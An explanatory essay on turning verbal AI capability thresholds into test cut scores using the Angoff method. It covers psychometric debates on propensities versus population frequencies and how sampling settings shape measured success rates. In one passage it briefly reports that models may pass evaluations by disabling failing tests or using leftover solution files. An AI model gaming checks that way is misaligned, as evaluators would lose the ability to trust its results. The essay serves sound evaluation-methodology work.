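# What an item success probability means for an AI model that is sampled, retried and given tools

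## Angoff cut scores and how language models are tested

The Angoff method sets the pass mark of a test. For each item (a single question or task), each judge on a panel estimates how likely an examinee who only just deserves to pass would be to get it right. Averaging the estimates across judges and adding them up over the items gives the cut score, which is the score an examinee needs to pass. Medical schools and licensing bodies use the method heavily.

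The examinees in the Angoff tradition are people, but developers and government institutes now also test language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Some of these tests check whether a model has become dangerous, for example whether it could break into a well-defended network on its own. Such tests need cut scores too. With a language model, the success probability a judge estimates for an item is no longer purely hypothetical, because a tester can run the same model on the same item hundreds of times and count the successes. However, the count depends on how the tester sets up the runs.

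### Angoff's two procedures

William H. Angoff, a researcher at the Educational Testing Service (ETS) in the United States, described the method in a 1971 handbook chapter, which ETS reissued in 1984 as *Scales, Norms, and Equivalent Scores*. Chapman (2014) notes in *Angovian Methods for Standard Setting in Medical Education* that the description takes up only nine sentences of the 93 pages, in two paragraphs and a footnote. Angoff attributed the idea to Ledyard Tucker, according to Zieky and Perie's *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*.

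In the main text, the judge decides whether a "minimally acceptable person" could answer each item correctly. Each yes scores one, each no scores zero, and the sum is the lowest passing score. In the footnote, which gives what Angoff called a slight variation, the judge states the probability that such a person would answer each item correctly, and the sum of these probabilities is the lowest passing score. Angoff added that the judge would in effect be picturing many such people and estimating the proportion who succeed, which may not be the same as one person's chance.

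Nearly everyone who uses the method today asks for probabilities, as the footnote suggested, though judges find them hard to give. Other researchers have gone back to yes-or-no ratings or added a "maybe" worth 0.5. Chapman thinks the footnote's variation was never slight. On a strict reading of the main text, an item either belongs to what every passing candidate must know or it doesn't, so a value of 0.6 has no place. Judges who give probabilities are predicting performance rather than saying what a candidate ought to be able to do. That is a fair complaint about a medical school, which has to vouch for what its graduates know. It has less force for a danger threshold, where the aim is to predict how a model of a given ability would score.

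A modern panel has perhaps 10 to 15 judges. They first agree on a description of the borderline examinee, the usual name now for Angoff's minimally acceptable person. Zieky and Perie suggest that judges who dislike probabilities imagine 100 borderline test takers and say how many would get the item right. On a multiple-choice item the answer should ordinarily be no lower than the chance of a lucky guess. Where estimates lie far apart, a judge with a high number and a judge with a low one explain their reasons, and everyone may revise. With J judges, and with pᵢⱼ for the probability that judge j gives to item i, the arithmetic is:

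cut score = Σᵢ (1/J) Σⱼ pᵢⱼ

Averaging the judges' estimates for each item and adding up the averages gives the cut score. An invented example has three judges and a test of four items, each worth one point.

| Item | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
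| Sum | 2.15 | 1.90 | 1.50 | 1.85 |

The cut score is 1.85 out of 4. An examinee who takes the test once can only score whole points, so the pass mark is 2. Had all three judges rated item C 0.2 higher, the cut score would have been 2.05 and the pass mark 3. On a short test, a modest change in the ratings of one item can therefore move the pass mark by a full point. The yes-or-no version loses some of the information in the ratings. If each judge said yes wherever the probability exceeds one half, the three totals would be 2, 2 and 1, and items C and D would contribute nothing.

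The 1.85 is the average score the judges expect from borderline examinees. Some will score above it and some below, and on a test of reasonable length roughly half should pass. Zieky and Perie say bluntly that there is no "true" cut score that a good enough panel could find. They also want the judges' guesses checked against data on how actual test takers perform.

### From a threshold in words to a score

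A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or regulator says that an AI model needs extra safeguards. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) compare it with two alternatives. A compute threshold limits the computation used to train a model, which is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm directly. This is more principled, but risk estimates are still very unreliable, so they recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now and use risk thresholds to help set them. Most developers' policies already compare capability thresholds with test results, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by the nonprofit evaluation group METR.

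But the thresholds are described in words, without test scores. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if, equipped with tools, it can find and develop working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about) in "many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". This criterion does not specify how many systems count as "many" or include a score on any test. A model can also reach this level if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective in July, has a threshold for models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make and deploy chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic concedes in the same document that it cannot yet specify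 in much detail which evaluations will decide whether a threshold has been passed. Its threshold for automated research does include numbers, such as a doubling of the rate of AI progress, but they refer to effects in the world rather than test scores.

AI companies use judgment as well as test scores to decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds", levels of performance chosen in advance, for its automated tests. A model that crosses one may have reached the capability threshold, so an internal group of company leaders weighs the result with all the other evidence. On August 7, 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for its model Astra, based on internal tests and expert assessments. The announcement does not identify a score that decided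 the matter. Constantin (2026) then reported, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the framework itself was under revision. By September 1, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI had concluded that the model did meet the threshold. In February, Anthropic (2026) had decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of Anthropic's thresholds for AI research, but added that ruling this out with confidence now required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

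Outside reviewers have asked for more precise thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every developer it graded below 25% on defining how much risk the developer would tolerate, and objected to words like "severe" and "acceptable" being used without measurable conditions. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, asks developers to publish the score ranges that would show whether a model has a capability, and to disclose whether they chose those ranges before or after running the test. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) accepts either a test score or a verbal level such as "high-school level" as a threshold, provided that experts can agree on whether a result exceeds it. It calls for settling disagreements about the threshold while the test is being designed, before there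 are any results.

A developer who has stated a capability threshold in words still needs a way to turn it into a score, and educational testers built methods like Angoff's for that purpose. Cizek, Bunch and Koons (2004), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Setting Performance Standards*, repeat the measurement theorist Michael Kane's distinction between a performance standard, which is the concept of the minimally adequate level of performance for some purpose, and a passing score, which is the point on the score scale that represents it. A capability threshold is a performance standard in this sense. To find the matching score, a panel would agree on a description of a borderline model, a hypothetical model that only just reaches the threshold. Each panelist would estimate that model's chance of success on each item, and the panel would average the estimates for each item and add up the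 averages. The panel could finish before anyone tested the new model, and others could inspect its reasoning item by item. The result would only be a recommendation. In education, as Cizek and colleagues point out, a board or agency with the authority to do so adopts, changes or rejects the cut score.

Searches of the literature up to December 2026 found no Angoff panel for an AI capability threshold. The idea joins two fields that have had little contact, and the case for it rests on argument rather than a record of use. The nearest practice comes from the security company Irregular, whose *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* suggests fixing a success rate, say 10%, and finding the task difficulty at which a model's success falls to that rate. An Angoff judge does the reverse, estimating the success rate for an item of given difficulty. Some researchers have also graded language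 models against the pass marks of human exams. *Can We Trust AI to Govern AI?* (2025) used professional certificates in privacy and AI governance, for which the pass mark is roughly 66 to 83% of questions correct. This comparison shows whether a model scores like a passing professional, but nobody set those marks with a borderline model in mind.

Judges setting a danger threshold would lack the experience of teachers on an exam panel, who have each met dozens of borderline students. The judges would usually be describing a model that does not exist yet, and their best substitute for experience would be earlier models' results on the same items. To interpret those results, they would have to know how testers produce them.

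### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. After "The capital of Australia is", it might give "Canberra" 0.95 and "Sydney" 0.03, with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until the model produces a token that marks the end. Many current models write out long working before they answer, so a single answer can involve thousands of draws. One different draw near the start may change the working that follows, so the same model can answer the same question correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on the next. A number called the temperature controls how evenly the draw spreads over the possible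 tokens. At the lowest setting, the software always takes the most likely token.

Running a model does not ordinarily change its weights, the numbers set by training. During a run, the model also uses the text in front of it, called its context. If the tester clears the context and poses the item again, nothing carries over from the first run. Each such fresh start is an attempt. Exam boards cannot measure one person's chance of success on an item by asking it a hundred times, because the person would remember the question. They could do this with a model. If it succeeded in 30 of 100 attempts, they would estimate its single-attempt success rate, written p, at about 0.3.

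Tests of dangerous capabilities often use an agent, which is a language model in a loop with tools. The model writes a command, such as an instruction to scan a network. The surrounding software, called the scaffold, runs the command and adds the output to the context, and the model uses that output to write its next command. The loop continues until the model submits a result or uses up its allowance. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes setting agents to break into a simulated network that it had built with no deliberately planted way in. The two Astra models succeeded in every completed run, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not carry over to the versions the public can use. The phrase "completed run" implies a rule about which runs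 count.

So the tester has made a string of decisions before the first token appears. These are the main ones, and together they make up the settings of the test:

- Temperature: how evenly the random draw spreads over the possible next tokens.
- Prompt: what the instructions tell the model, including any hints or worked examples.
- Attempts: how many fresh starts the model gets on an item, and how many of them have to succeed.
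- Feedback: whether the model finds out that an answer was wrong while it can still change it.
- Tools: what the model can operate, for instance a web browser or a program that runs code.
- Scaffold: how the software runs the loop, and what it keeps when the context fills up.
- Token budget: how much text the model may read and write before the attempt ends.

OpenAI's framework calls for testing with the highest-capability system settings, the best scaffolds available at the time and a version of the model that almost never refuses, because the test should approximate what a determined attacker could extract. Even then, the company treats the result as a lower bound on the model's capability. In practice, tests can be less thorough. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed the first year of its policy and admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as best-of-N, in which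 the tester collects several answers and keeps the best.

Exam rules settle most of these conditions. Candidates sit the paper once, in a fixed time, with or without a calculator, and don't learn their marks halfway through. Every judge on an Angoff panel knows this, so the question doesn't have to state it. But suppose item C in the table is a task of finding and exploiting a flaw in a piece of software, and the examinee is a borderline model. If Judge 2 writes down 0.3, we can't tell from that number which of the listed settings the judge assumed.

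## Whose success rate the probability describes

Even if Judge 2 spells out the settings behind the 0.3 for item C, the number could mean either one borderline examinee's chance of success or the share of a group of borderline examinees who would succeed. Exam boards have rarely needed to choose, because the two figures are the same when each candidate answers each item once. The choice can matter a great deal when a language model tries the same item many times.

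### Two meanings in one footnote

Angoff gave both meanings in consecutive sentences of his footnote, which Chapman reprints. He wrote of the probability that one person "would" answer correctly, then of the proportion of many who "could", and added up "these probabilities, or proportions" as if they were interchangeable. When Zieky asked him in the early 1980s whether "could" or "would" was the right word in the main text, Angoff replied that he did not think it mattered very much. Later practice has leaned towards the proportion of a group. In a typical modern description that Chapman quotes, judges estimate the percentage of hypothetical borderline examinees who will respond correctly. Zieky and Perie also describe a proportion, using 100 imaginary test takers.

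A propensity is one examinee's own tendency to succeed on an item. It is the share of attempts that would succeed in the long run if the examinee could repeat the item under the same conditions, with no memory of earlier attempts. A population frequency is the share of a group of examinees who would succeed on the item. Write pₘ for the propensity of member m in a group of M examinees. If each member makes one attempt, the expected population frequency is the average of the propensities:

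expected population frequency = (1/M) Σₘ pₘ

Very different groups of borderline models can have the same average success rate on an item. In one group, half the models might always succeed and the other half always fail. In another, every model might succeed on half of its attempts. A judge who pictures either group will write down 0.5, and a tester who gives every model one attempt will see about half of them succeed.

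If each model instead gets ten attempts and needs only one success, the success probability in the all-or-nothing group stays at 0.5, because every model that failed the first time keeps failing. In the coin-flip group, a model's chance of failing ten times in a row is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001, so the success probability rises to about 0.999. The table adds a mixed group, where half the models succeed on 90% of their attempts and the other half on 10%.

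| Group | Success in one attempt | At least one success in two | At least one success in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Mixed | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Coin-flip | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.999 |

For any group with an average propensity of 0.5, the expected rate of at least one success in ten independent attempts lies between 0.5 and 0.999, and the judge's 0.5 does not narrow that range.

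Real items could resemble either extreme. Repeated attempts may help very little on an item that depends on one obscure fact, such as the layout of an old file format, because the model's training data either covered that fact well enough or did not. If an item is a long series of routine steps, a model that can do each step may still make a mistake somewhere on half of its attempts.

Angoff could safely treat probabilities and proportions as interchangeable for an exam that everyone sits once, because the cut score depends only on the average propensity for each item. An item would add 0.5 to the cut score whichever group in the table the judge had in mind. A second attempt would distinguish the groups, since every model in the all-or-nothing group would repeat its first result, but only about half of those in the coin-flip group would. An exam board can't make this comparison because its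 candidates remember the items.

### Chance in the person or chance in the draw

The same ambiguity runs through item response theory, the statistical theory behind most large national and international school assessments. Its models give the probability that an examinee of a certain ability answers a certain item correctly. One of the simplest comes from the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. The reliability of a test, like its other traditional properties, depends on which population takes it, and Rasch, in *An Individualistic Approach to Item Analysis* (1966), wanted models in which the population could be ignored. He gave every pairing of a person with an item its own probability:

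P(correct) = ξε / (1 + ξε)

Here ξ is the person's ability and ε is the item's easiness, and their product is the odds of a correct answer. Someone with ability 1 has a probability of 0.5 on an item of easiness 1 and has a probability of 0.2 on an item of easiness 0.25.

Rasch knew that a researcher might measure such a probability directly by repeating the item, as in experiments on perception, where the experimenter presents the same stimulus many times and counts the responses. But people did somewhat better on an intelligence test the second time, and Rasch was almost certain that they would recognise several of the questions after a few repetitions, so he saw little prospect of estimating the probability this way. He instead assumed that a person's ability and an item's easiness multiply, which he admitted might look bold or even artificial. Together with independence between answers,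 that assumption lets a researcher fit the model to one answer per person per item. Rasch took no position on whether answers really occur by chance, and thought a probabilistic model could be useful even if every answer had a full causal explanation.

*On the Sampling Theory Foundations of Item Response Theory Models* (Holland, 1990) distinguishes two readings of P(θ), the probability of success at ability θ. On the "stochastic subject" reading, P(θ) is a propensity, the chance that one particular person with ability θ succeeds. On the "random sampling" reading, P(θ) is a population frequency, the share of people with ability θ who succeed, and the only chance involved is in which of those people the tester draws.

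In *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement* (2003), the psychometrician Denny Borsboom imagines a man named John, whose intelligence is two standard deviations below average and whose probability of correctly completing "2 + 2 = .." is 0.70. A stochastic subject theorist takes this to mean that John himself has a 70% chance of answering correctly. A random sampling theorist takes it to mean that 70% of people at John's level of intelligence will answer correctly. On this second reading, the probability doesn't describe John's own chance, and each person at his level might be certain to succeed or certain to fail.

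The choice affects how statisticians fit the models. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) explain in *Item Response Theory* that a statistician who adopts the stochastic subject reading estimates each person's ability as a separate unknown number. One who adopts random sampling treats abilities as draws from a population and estimates their distribution. With very many people and items, the two approaches give similar estimates, so ordinary exam data give little reason to prefer one. Some theorists left both options open. Allan Birnbaum's chapter *Some Latent Trait Models*, in Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick's 1968 textbook on mental test scores, introduces the probability as that of "a randomly selected examinee of given ability". It then allows the random selection to be among people alone or among both people and repetitions.

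A good fit to exam data does not show that P(θ) is any person's own propensity to succeed. Ellis and van den Wollenberg (1993), in *Local homogeneity in latent trait models*, point out that ordinary models do not imply that the two are equal. They call this further assumption local homogeneity, and prove that it holds exactly when the same model holds in every subpopulation. It fails in the all-or-nothing group, where the probability is 0.5 for the whole group but 1 for the subgroup that always succeeds, and no member has a propensity of 0.5.

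In the 1940s, the sociologist Louis Guttman proposed a model in which a person's responses involve no chance. As Sijtsma and Junker (2006) describe it in *Item Response Theory*, a person is certain to succeed on an item if their ability reaches its difficulty, and certain to fail otherwise. If a panel's borderline examinees had abilities scattered just above and just below an item's difficulty, they would be an all-or-nothing group under Guttman's model, with some certain to succeed and the rest certain to fail. Sijtsma and Junker add that real data are usually messier.

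### Mr Brown

Lord and Novick needed a probability for the individual because of how they defined a true score, the score a person would have without random error. Chen and colleagues state the definition as the average number of correct answers over infinitely many independent sittings of the same test, assuming the person doesn't remember the items. The idea comes from astronomy. An astronomer who measures a distant planet's position many times can average the scattered readings because the errors tend to cancel out. But people who take the same test many times learn and get tired, so their later scores are not independent measurements of the same quantity.

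Their solution, which Borsboom retells, was a thought experiment that the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld had published in 1959. Someone asks a Mr Brown whether he favours the United Nations, then brainwashes him and asks again. Mr Brown is unsure, so his answer is sometimes favourable and sometimes unfavourable. After many rounds, the proportion of favourable answers estimates his probability of giving one. The brainwashing makes his answers independent. Without it, the proportion would partly reflect his memory of earlier answers.

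In 1966, the psychologist William Rozeboom proposed a different thought experiment, in which the tester makes many replicas of each person and tests each replica once. In another version, the person takes an endless series of different tests equivalent to the original. Borsboom, borrowing Rozeboom's phrase, thinks all of these only "convey some feeling" for what an individual's probability might be.

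Lord and Novick called the resulting distribution a propensity distribution, although the thought experiment produces a frequency. Frequencies are evidence about propensities, but the two are not identical. A coin with a propensity of 0.5 to fall heads could fall tails forever, however unlikely that is. Borsboom also notes that a propensity belongs, more accurately, to the coin together with the arrangement for tossing it. Similarly, a language model's propensity to succeed on an item belongs to the weights together with the settings, so a tester who changes the token budget is measuring a different propensity.

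### Are individual propensities needed?

Holland preferred random sampling, though he described his own address as "decidedly one-sided". Borsboom quotes Jules Ellis's later report that Holland had told him the stochastic subject hypothesis was a bad one: "Like God, it is not needed." The objection is that if each person answers each item once, a statistician can state and fit the entire model in terms of groups, and giving each person their own probability adds no prediction about those answers. Even the true score can be defined without imagining one person tested repeatedly. *Combining Classical Test Theory and Item Response Theory* (2003) defines it as the average over people with the same ability.

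Borsboom replies to critics who find the brainwashing ridiculous that random sampling depends on a thought experiment too. Psychologists rarely draw people at random from a well-defined population. He says "sampling" often means only that they have not tested all six billion people on earth. Nor has anyone gathered the people who share John's exact level of intelligence and drawn from them repeatedly. Borsboom also argues that propensities are useful. They help unify the different theories of testing, and a psychologist whose theory concerns individuals can use them to derive predictions about groups. He doubts that any philosophical argument will settle the matter and leaves it to psychologists, who would have to say whether a concept such as intelligence applies within a person or only to differences between people.

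Holland's position is suitably parsimonious for exams, but it does not carry over to language models. A tester can collect repeated answers from the same model, and the population frequency on the first attempt does not predict the later ones. The all-or-nothing group and the coin-flip group both have a frequency of 0.5 on the first attempt, but their results differ widely after repeated attempts. Predicting the result of ten attempts therefore requires knowing each model's propensity.

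### Washing a model's memory

Lazarsfeld's procedure has several requirements, and a tester can meet each of them with a language model.

Mr Brown has to be the same person throughout, and likewise every attempt has to come from the same model. Running a model does not ordinarily change its weights, so the tester only has to use the same version each time. This takes some care, because a company can replace the model behind a product without renaming it.

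No attempt may influence a later one. If the model only answers questions, clearing the context usually ensures this. An agent, however, may also have saved a file, locked an account or damaged the machine it was attacking, and the tester has to undo these changes before the next attempt. This is laborious but possible when the agent's surroundings are simulated. Some chat products also store notes about earlier conversations, and the tester has to switch this feature off.

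The question and the circumstances have to stay the same across attempts. A human examinee might be hungry in the second session or sit in a noisier room. A model's prompt, tools and token budget are text and software, so the tester can reproduce them closely.

Finally, there has to be some chance variation for the proportion to describe. Lazarsfeld assumed that Mr Brown was uncertain. We don't need to assume this of a model, because drawing tokens at random ordinarily produces the variation. The procedure would still work for a model that gave the same answer every time, and the model's propensity would be 0 or 1.

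Once a tester has met these requirements, the share of successful attempts estimates the model's propensity under the chosen settings. With 30 successes in 100 attempts, the 95% margin of error is about ±0.09. Rozeboom's fantasy is just as practicable, because a tester can run copies of the same weights on many machines at the same time. There is then no memory of an earlier attempt to erase.

Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, draw the same contrast with human testing, but more cautiously. They write that separate sessions make it easier to design approximately independent measurements but do not guarantee independence.

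Testers can therefore estimate a model's success probability directly, which Rasch thought a remote possibility, and can also check his multiplication rule directly. Suppose that model A succeeds on 50% of attempts at one item and 20% at another, and model B succeeds on 80% of attempts at the first item. B's odds on the first item are four times A's, so the rule predicts that B's odds on the other item will also be four times A's, which means a success rate of 50%. A tester can check this prediction by running B on that item repeatedly. Testers can also check local homogeneity by measuring the propensities of several models of similar ability and seeing whether they agree. Borsboom called local homogeneity untestable for people because it concerns what would happen after repeated brainwashing.

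### Checking independence

Borsboom says that independent observations of the same unit don't exist in the real world, although it would be hair-splitting to object to assuming independence for dice. Whether the assumption is as harmless for model runs depends on how carefully the tester resets everything between attempts. If attempts are independent, the success rate should be the same just after a success as just after a failure, and the same in the first 50 attempts as in the last 50, apart from sampling error. A rising success rate could mean that something is carrying over between attempts, such as a file that contains half of the solution.

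Clearing the context does not ensure that results on different items are independent. One worry with people, as Sijtsma and Junker note, is that they learn as they work through a long test, which a model that starts every item afresh can't do. However, *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) points out that memory is not the real issue. Among models of the same measured ability, success on one item may still be informative about success on another, because both may depend on some further factor.

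If a test has 20 items, each with an average propensity of 0.5 among borderline models, the cut score is 10 whether or not the items are independent, because the average total score is the sum of the item averages. If every model has a propensity of 0.5 on each item and the results are independent, about 74% of the models will score between 8 and 12. In the extreme case where success on all 20 items depends entirely on familiarity with one type of software, and half the models have it, half will score 20 and the rest 0. A cut score of 10 then separates the models that know the software from those that don't, although the panel described all of them as borderline.

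### One model run many times is still one respondent

Takayama and Shimizu warn that querying the same fixed model repeatedly may reduce the noise in its results but does not add independent respondents. Their statistical method treats all of a model's answers as coming from a single respondent, however many times the tester runs it.

How much this matters depends on how much the propensities vary between models. Suppose a tester wants the population frequency for a large class of models, picks ten of them at random and runs each one 100 times. If the class resembles the coin-flip group, the standard error of the estimate (the typical size of its sampling error) is about 0.016, the same as if the tester had run 1,000 different models once each. If it resembles the all-or-nothing group, the standard error is about 0.16, because the 99 repeat runs of each model add no information. A report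 should therefore give the number of different models as well as the total number of runs.

Ten models may not amount to ten independent respondents either, because developers often build several models from the same base or train them on overlapping data. Takayama and Shimizu caution that related models can violate the independence assumption. When they applied their method to MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions, they found response patterns associated with model family. If one model in a family can handle the obscure file format, the others may be able to as well.

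A tester who only wants to know whether one particular model is dangerous can ignore this problem. The tester needs to know that model's propensity, and repeated runs are the right way to measure it. The problem matters again when a panel uses results from existing models to judge what a borderline model would do.

### The borderline model is still imaginary

The most serious limit on the analogy with Mr Brown is that a tester can only erase the memory of a model that exists. The panel has to estimate the propensity of a borderline model, which may exist only as a description. Results from real models may do little to narrow the estimate. On AISI's simulated network, both Astra models succeeded in every completed run and GPT-5.6 Sol in none, so a model of intermediate ability could have almost any success rate.

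Rasch's rule would narrow the gap if it held for language models. Model A has success rates of 50% and 20% on two items. If the panel placed the borderline model at twice A's ability, the borderline model's odds of success would be twice A's on both items, giving success rates of about 67% and 33%. The panel would then judge one ability instead of a separate probability for every item. But the easiness of each item has to be estimated from data on many models, and Takayama and Shimizu point out that tens or hundreds of models can give much less precise estimates than the large samples available in human testing. The panel would also have to decide how "twice A's ability" relates to a threshold stated in words.

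The judge's estimate can still be checked, because a model's propensities can be measured. If someone later builds a model that fits the panel's description, a tester can run it on the item and might find that the estimate of 0.3 was too low. No exam board could do this for an individual candidate. But testing one model would not settle the question for every possible model that fits the description, because their propensities on the same item could differ. The borderline group that Angoff asked judges to picture would then consist of all those possible models.

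A judge may also write 0.5 because she doesn't know whether a borderline model could do the task at all. Borsboom considers defining a person's true score as a researcher's degree of belief, and observes that a researcher with no information about anyone would have to give everyone the same score before the test. Most psychometricians want a true score to be a fact about the examinee, but in an Angoff panel the judge's ignorance can easily end up in the number. If she thinks it equally likely that the borderline model always succeeds and that it never does, her 0.5 behaves like the success rate of the all-or-nothing group, and allowing ten attempts should not change it.

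A panel could find out what a judge means by also asking how likely the borderline model is to succeed on a second attempt if its first fails. A judge with the all-or-nothing group in mind should answer 0, as should a judge whose 0.5 expresses doubt about whether the model can do the task at all. A judge with the coin-flip group in mind should answer 0.5. A judge with the mixed group in mind should answer 0.18, because most of the models that fail the first time are the ones that succeed on only 10% of their attempts.

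## What one measured success rate averages over

Suppose a tester runs a model on item C 100 times and it succeeds 30 times, a success rate of 0.3. If the tester used two versions of the instructions, for 50 runs each, the model may have succeeded 25 times with the first version and 5 times with the second. Its success rate is then about 0.5 with the first version and 0.1 with the second, and 0.3 applies only to an equal mix of the two. If the tester had used the first version for three quarters of the runs, the expected success rate would have been 0.4.

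None of these figures is a mistake. Philosophers of probability call the difficulty of choosing among them the reference class problem. An insurer who wants the chance that a particular house will burn down this year can look up how often wooden houses burn, or houses on that street, or houses whose owners smoke. The house may belong to all of these classes, and their frequencies differ. More data on fires would make each frequency more precise but wouldn't show which one to use, so the insurer has to choose according to what the estimate is for.

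A tester makes the same kind of choice by deciding which conditions to hold fixed, which to vary and in what proportions. If the tester held everything fixed, including the prompt, the machine and the random seed (the number that starts the software's random draws), every run would ordinarily produce the same answer, and the success rate could only be 0 or 1. So a judge who writes 0.3 as one model's propensity must be allowing something to vary.

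### Sources of variation

The most obvious source of variation in a measured success rate is the random draw of tokens, and the wording of the prompt is another. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, divides the variation in test results into parts that come from the items, the prompts, the graders, the temperature and plain repetition. The researcher first has to classify each condition as fixed or as a sample from a wider range. Sometimes it is right to fix a condition. For example, a team that will use one particular language model as its grader needs to know how that grader behaves, so an average over several graders would not help.

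In one of Messing's experiments, three language models graded 141 items from a safety test, using five versions of the grading instructions, three temperatures and eight repetitions. The graders' disagreements about particular items accounted for 44% of the variation, and wording and temperature for less than 5% each. On MMLU, where every question has a known answer, wording accounted for only 0.5%. But Messing had kept the versions similar, and cites earlier work in which formatting alone produced a 76-point spread in accuracy. The measured effect of wording therefore depends partly on how much the tester varies it.

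A tester who uses a single prompt can't see this variation, even with a longer test. In Messing's simulations, 95% confidence intervals that ignored the choice of prompt, grader and temperature contained the true value 42% of the time on the smallest tests and 7% on the largest. Adding items narrowed the intervals but didn't correct the error from fixing those choices.

Grader error can matter most on the hardest items. If a grader rejects a share a of correct answers and accepts a share b of wrong ones, the tester will observe:

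observed rate = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b

If a grader rejects 10% of correct answers (a = 0.10) and accepts 5% of wrong ones (b = 0.05), a model with a true success rate of 0.50 on an item has an observed rate of 0.475, which is close enough for most purposes. But if the true rate is 0.02, the observed rate is 0.067, more than three times the true rate, and most of the apparent successes are wrong answers. A thousand more attempts would make the estimate of 0.067 more precise but would not correct the grader's errors.

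The tester therefore has to check the grader separately. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), which a group of government institutes wrote for outside evaluators, calls for comparing automated grades with human ones on a representative sample. It also warns that models may pass by exploiting loopholes, such as disabling a failing test or finding a solution file left in the test environment.

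An agent's success also varies with the state of that environment. A server on a simulated network may start too slowly in some runs for the agent to find it, or a website the agent relies on may change from one day to the next. Averaging over such problems is reasonable if a real attacker would meet them too. If they are faults in the simulation, the tester should fix them and run the item again.

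The model can also vary. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), OpenAI warns that identical requests may produce slightly different outputs over time, and supplies a "system fingerprint" with each response to help users track changes. The same weights may also perform differently at different hosting companies, because some store them at lower numerical precision and some limit how much text the model can read. A success rate measured over several months, or through two hosts, may therefore average over systems that differ in ability.

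### What temperature does to an item

The software calculates the token probabilities from scores that the model gives to the tokens. If token i has score zᵢ and the temperature is T, its probability is:

P(i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Here exp(x) means e to the power x, with e about 2.718. A low temperature magnifies the gaps between scores, so the leading token takes nearly all the probability. A high temperature shrinks the gaps. At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, and the software simply takes the token with the highest score. With only three tokens, scoring 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are:

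| Temperature | Token with score 2 | Token with score 1 | Token with score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

Suppose success on an item depends on drawing one correct token. If that token has the highest score, raising the temperature from 0 to 2 cuts the success rate from 1 to 0.51. If it has the second-highest score, the same change raises the success rate from 0 to 0.31. A panel that learns of a change in temperature therefore can't correct its estimates by moving them all in the same direction.

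A real vocabulary is much larger, and its unlikely tokens matter at high temperatures. If we add 100,000 nonsensical tokens to the example, each with a score of −15, together they account for about 0.3% of the draws at T = 1, 11% at T = 1.3 and 91% at T = 2. A slightly higher temperature makes the second-ranked token more likely, but at high temperatures it too becomes less likely as the nonsensical tokens take up most of the draws.

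Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) found this pattern in complete answers in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*. They ran four fairly small open models on coding, mathematics and multiple-choice questions, typically drawing 1,500 answers per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. As the temperature rose, the success rate on nearly every question either fell from 1 or climbed from 0 to a single peak and then fell. Some of the questions that started at 0 were easy, and the model needed only a slight rise in temperature to move away from a wrong first choice. The best temperature also depends on how many attempts the model gets.

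Average accuracy may change little within the usual range of temperatures. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) compared temperatures 0 and 1 for four models on 1,094 questions of factual recall, and the rate of complete recall changed by at most 0.46 percentage points. Success rates on individual questions could still have changed, with gains on some offsetting losses on others. This wouldn't matter to someone who needs only the average, but an Angoff panel would also need the rates for individual questions.

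Default temperatures are mostly between 0.6 and 1.0, and some models lose a great deal of accuracy just above that range. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (La Rosa, 2026) tested thirteen small open models on 50 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. When La Rosa raised the temperature from 0.7 to 1.3, six models lost between 17 and 38 percentage points and the other seven lost at most 10. Many more of the six models' runs reached the length limit or ended without a final answer, often because the text had turned into nonsense. The number of completed wrong answers did not increase.

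Two of these models, Llama-3.1-8B and Hermes-3-8B, share the same base model and differ only in their later training, yet Llama lost 38 points of accuracy and Hermes lost 19. La Rosa could recover most of the lost accuracy by discarding the least likely tokens before each draw, which many systems do by default. So a judge who knows that the temperature was 1.3 would also need to know whether the software discards unlikely tokens.

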